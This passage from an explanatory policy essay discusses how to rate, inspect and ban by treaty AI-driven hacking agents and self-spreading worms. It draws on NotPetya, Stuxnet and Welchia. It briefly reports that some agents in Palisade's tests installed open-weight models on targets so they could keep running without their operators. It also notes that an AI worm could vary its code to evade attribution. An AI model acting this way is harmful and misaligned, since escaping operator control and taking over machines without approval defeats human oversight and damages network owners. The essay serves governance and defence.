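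The most important thing for a design rating to record is therefore probably whether an agent can keep running without its operator's computers. Even an agent that uses a private model might do so by installing an open-weight model on the target, as some agents did in Palisade's tests.

An inspector may not be allowed to see any of this. States keep their cyber tools secret, and even university researchers withhold details that could help criminals. Guan and colleagues left out how the agent's reasoning was structured and which tools it used, and are working with the university on a way for vetted researchers to request access. Even seeing the code would not be enough, because an agent's behaviour depends largely on the billions of numbers in its model, which nobody can read like ordinary instructions.

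The inspector could run the agent on his own networks, but these would be only a sample of the networks it could meet. He could also check the controls around the agent, such as who approves targets, where the model runs and whether an order to stop works. He would learn less from these checks about what the agent will try to do, but they are easier to repeat and do not require the owner to reveal every exploit.

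### Should states ban uncontrolled self-spread?

States could agree not to release anything that spreads through other people's computers without continuing human control. Both 2017 worms would have broken this rule. Investigators could have applied it without forecasting the damage, and could have checked for a violation by examining a recovered copy of the worm.

Capable states would give up little, since they can usually break into a network and choose their targets. They would also gain some protection from each other and from their own mistakes, such as NotPetya's damage to Russian companies.

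The wording would be difficult, however. If a person had to approve each organisation, Russian officers could have approved Maersk's Ukrainian office and still disabled the company worldwide. Requiring approval for each machine would close that gap but make large operations very slow. As a compromise, each approval could cover a fixed number of machines, say 50, with the limit enforced by something outside the malware.

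The term "self-spread" is also too narrow for AI. An agent on one server could log in to thousands of machines in turn and do just as much harm without copying itself. The rule would have to cover taking control of machines without approval, by whatever method. But a rule that broad would also apply to much ordinary automated hacking, including mass espionage, so states would be far less willing to sign it.

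An agreement on self-spreading malware could realistically cover only its release. A ban on testing would be harder to verify than a ban on nuclear tests, because seismometers in other countries can detect an underground explosion, while a worm on an isolated network produces no signal outside it. A ban on possession would achieve little, because the exploit is the hardest part of a worm to make, and an agency that keeps exploits for targeted operations could add the spreading code later.

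Even then, someone would have to identify the culprit, which took the United States more than seven months for each of the 2017 worms. An AI-driven worm could slow this by writing different attack code for each machine, leaving investigators fewer similarities to compare. Criminals would not be parties to the agreement, and North Korea might ignore it.

Some people would also want an exception for defence. Shakkottai and Srikant calculated that patches passed from machine to machine could outrun a worm, and Guan and colleagues suggest adapting their own worm to find and repair flaws. Requiring the owner's consent would permit most such uses, since a company could release a repair program on its own network, but it would rule out repairs to neglected home devices whose owners nobody can reach. That restriction is probably wise. In 2003 the Welchia worm removed another worm and downloaded Microsoft's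 patch without owners' consent, and its traffic overloaded the networks it was supposed to protect.

An isolated military target like Natanz is the harder exception, because an attacker cannot approve each step from outside. States could allow a worm there if it had a narrow target check and a fixed cap on copies. But the limits Stuxnet's builders put on copying did not work, and no rival could have inspected them beforehand.

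On balance, a ban on releasing uncapped worms is more promising than a limit on expected damage. A government accused of breaking a damage limit could always reply that its forecast had been reasonable, but that would not excuse releasing an uncapped worm. Governments could still use a severity scale to set the penalty, for example by agreeing in advance on sanctions for any Category 4 attack. The British centre plans to begin rating American incidents in 2027, but Ukraine would need a similar body before such a penalty could protect it from another NotPetya.
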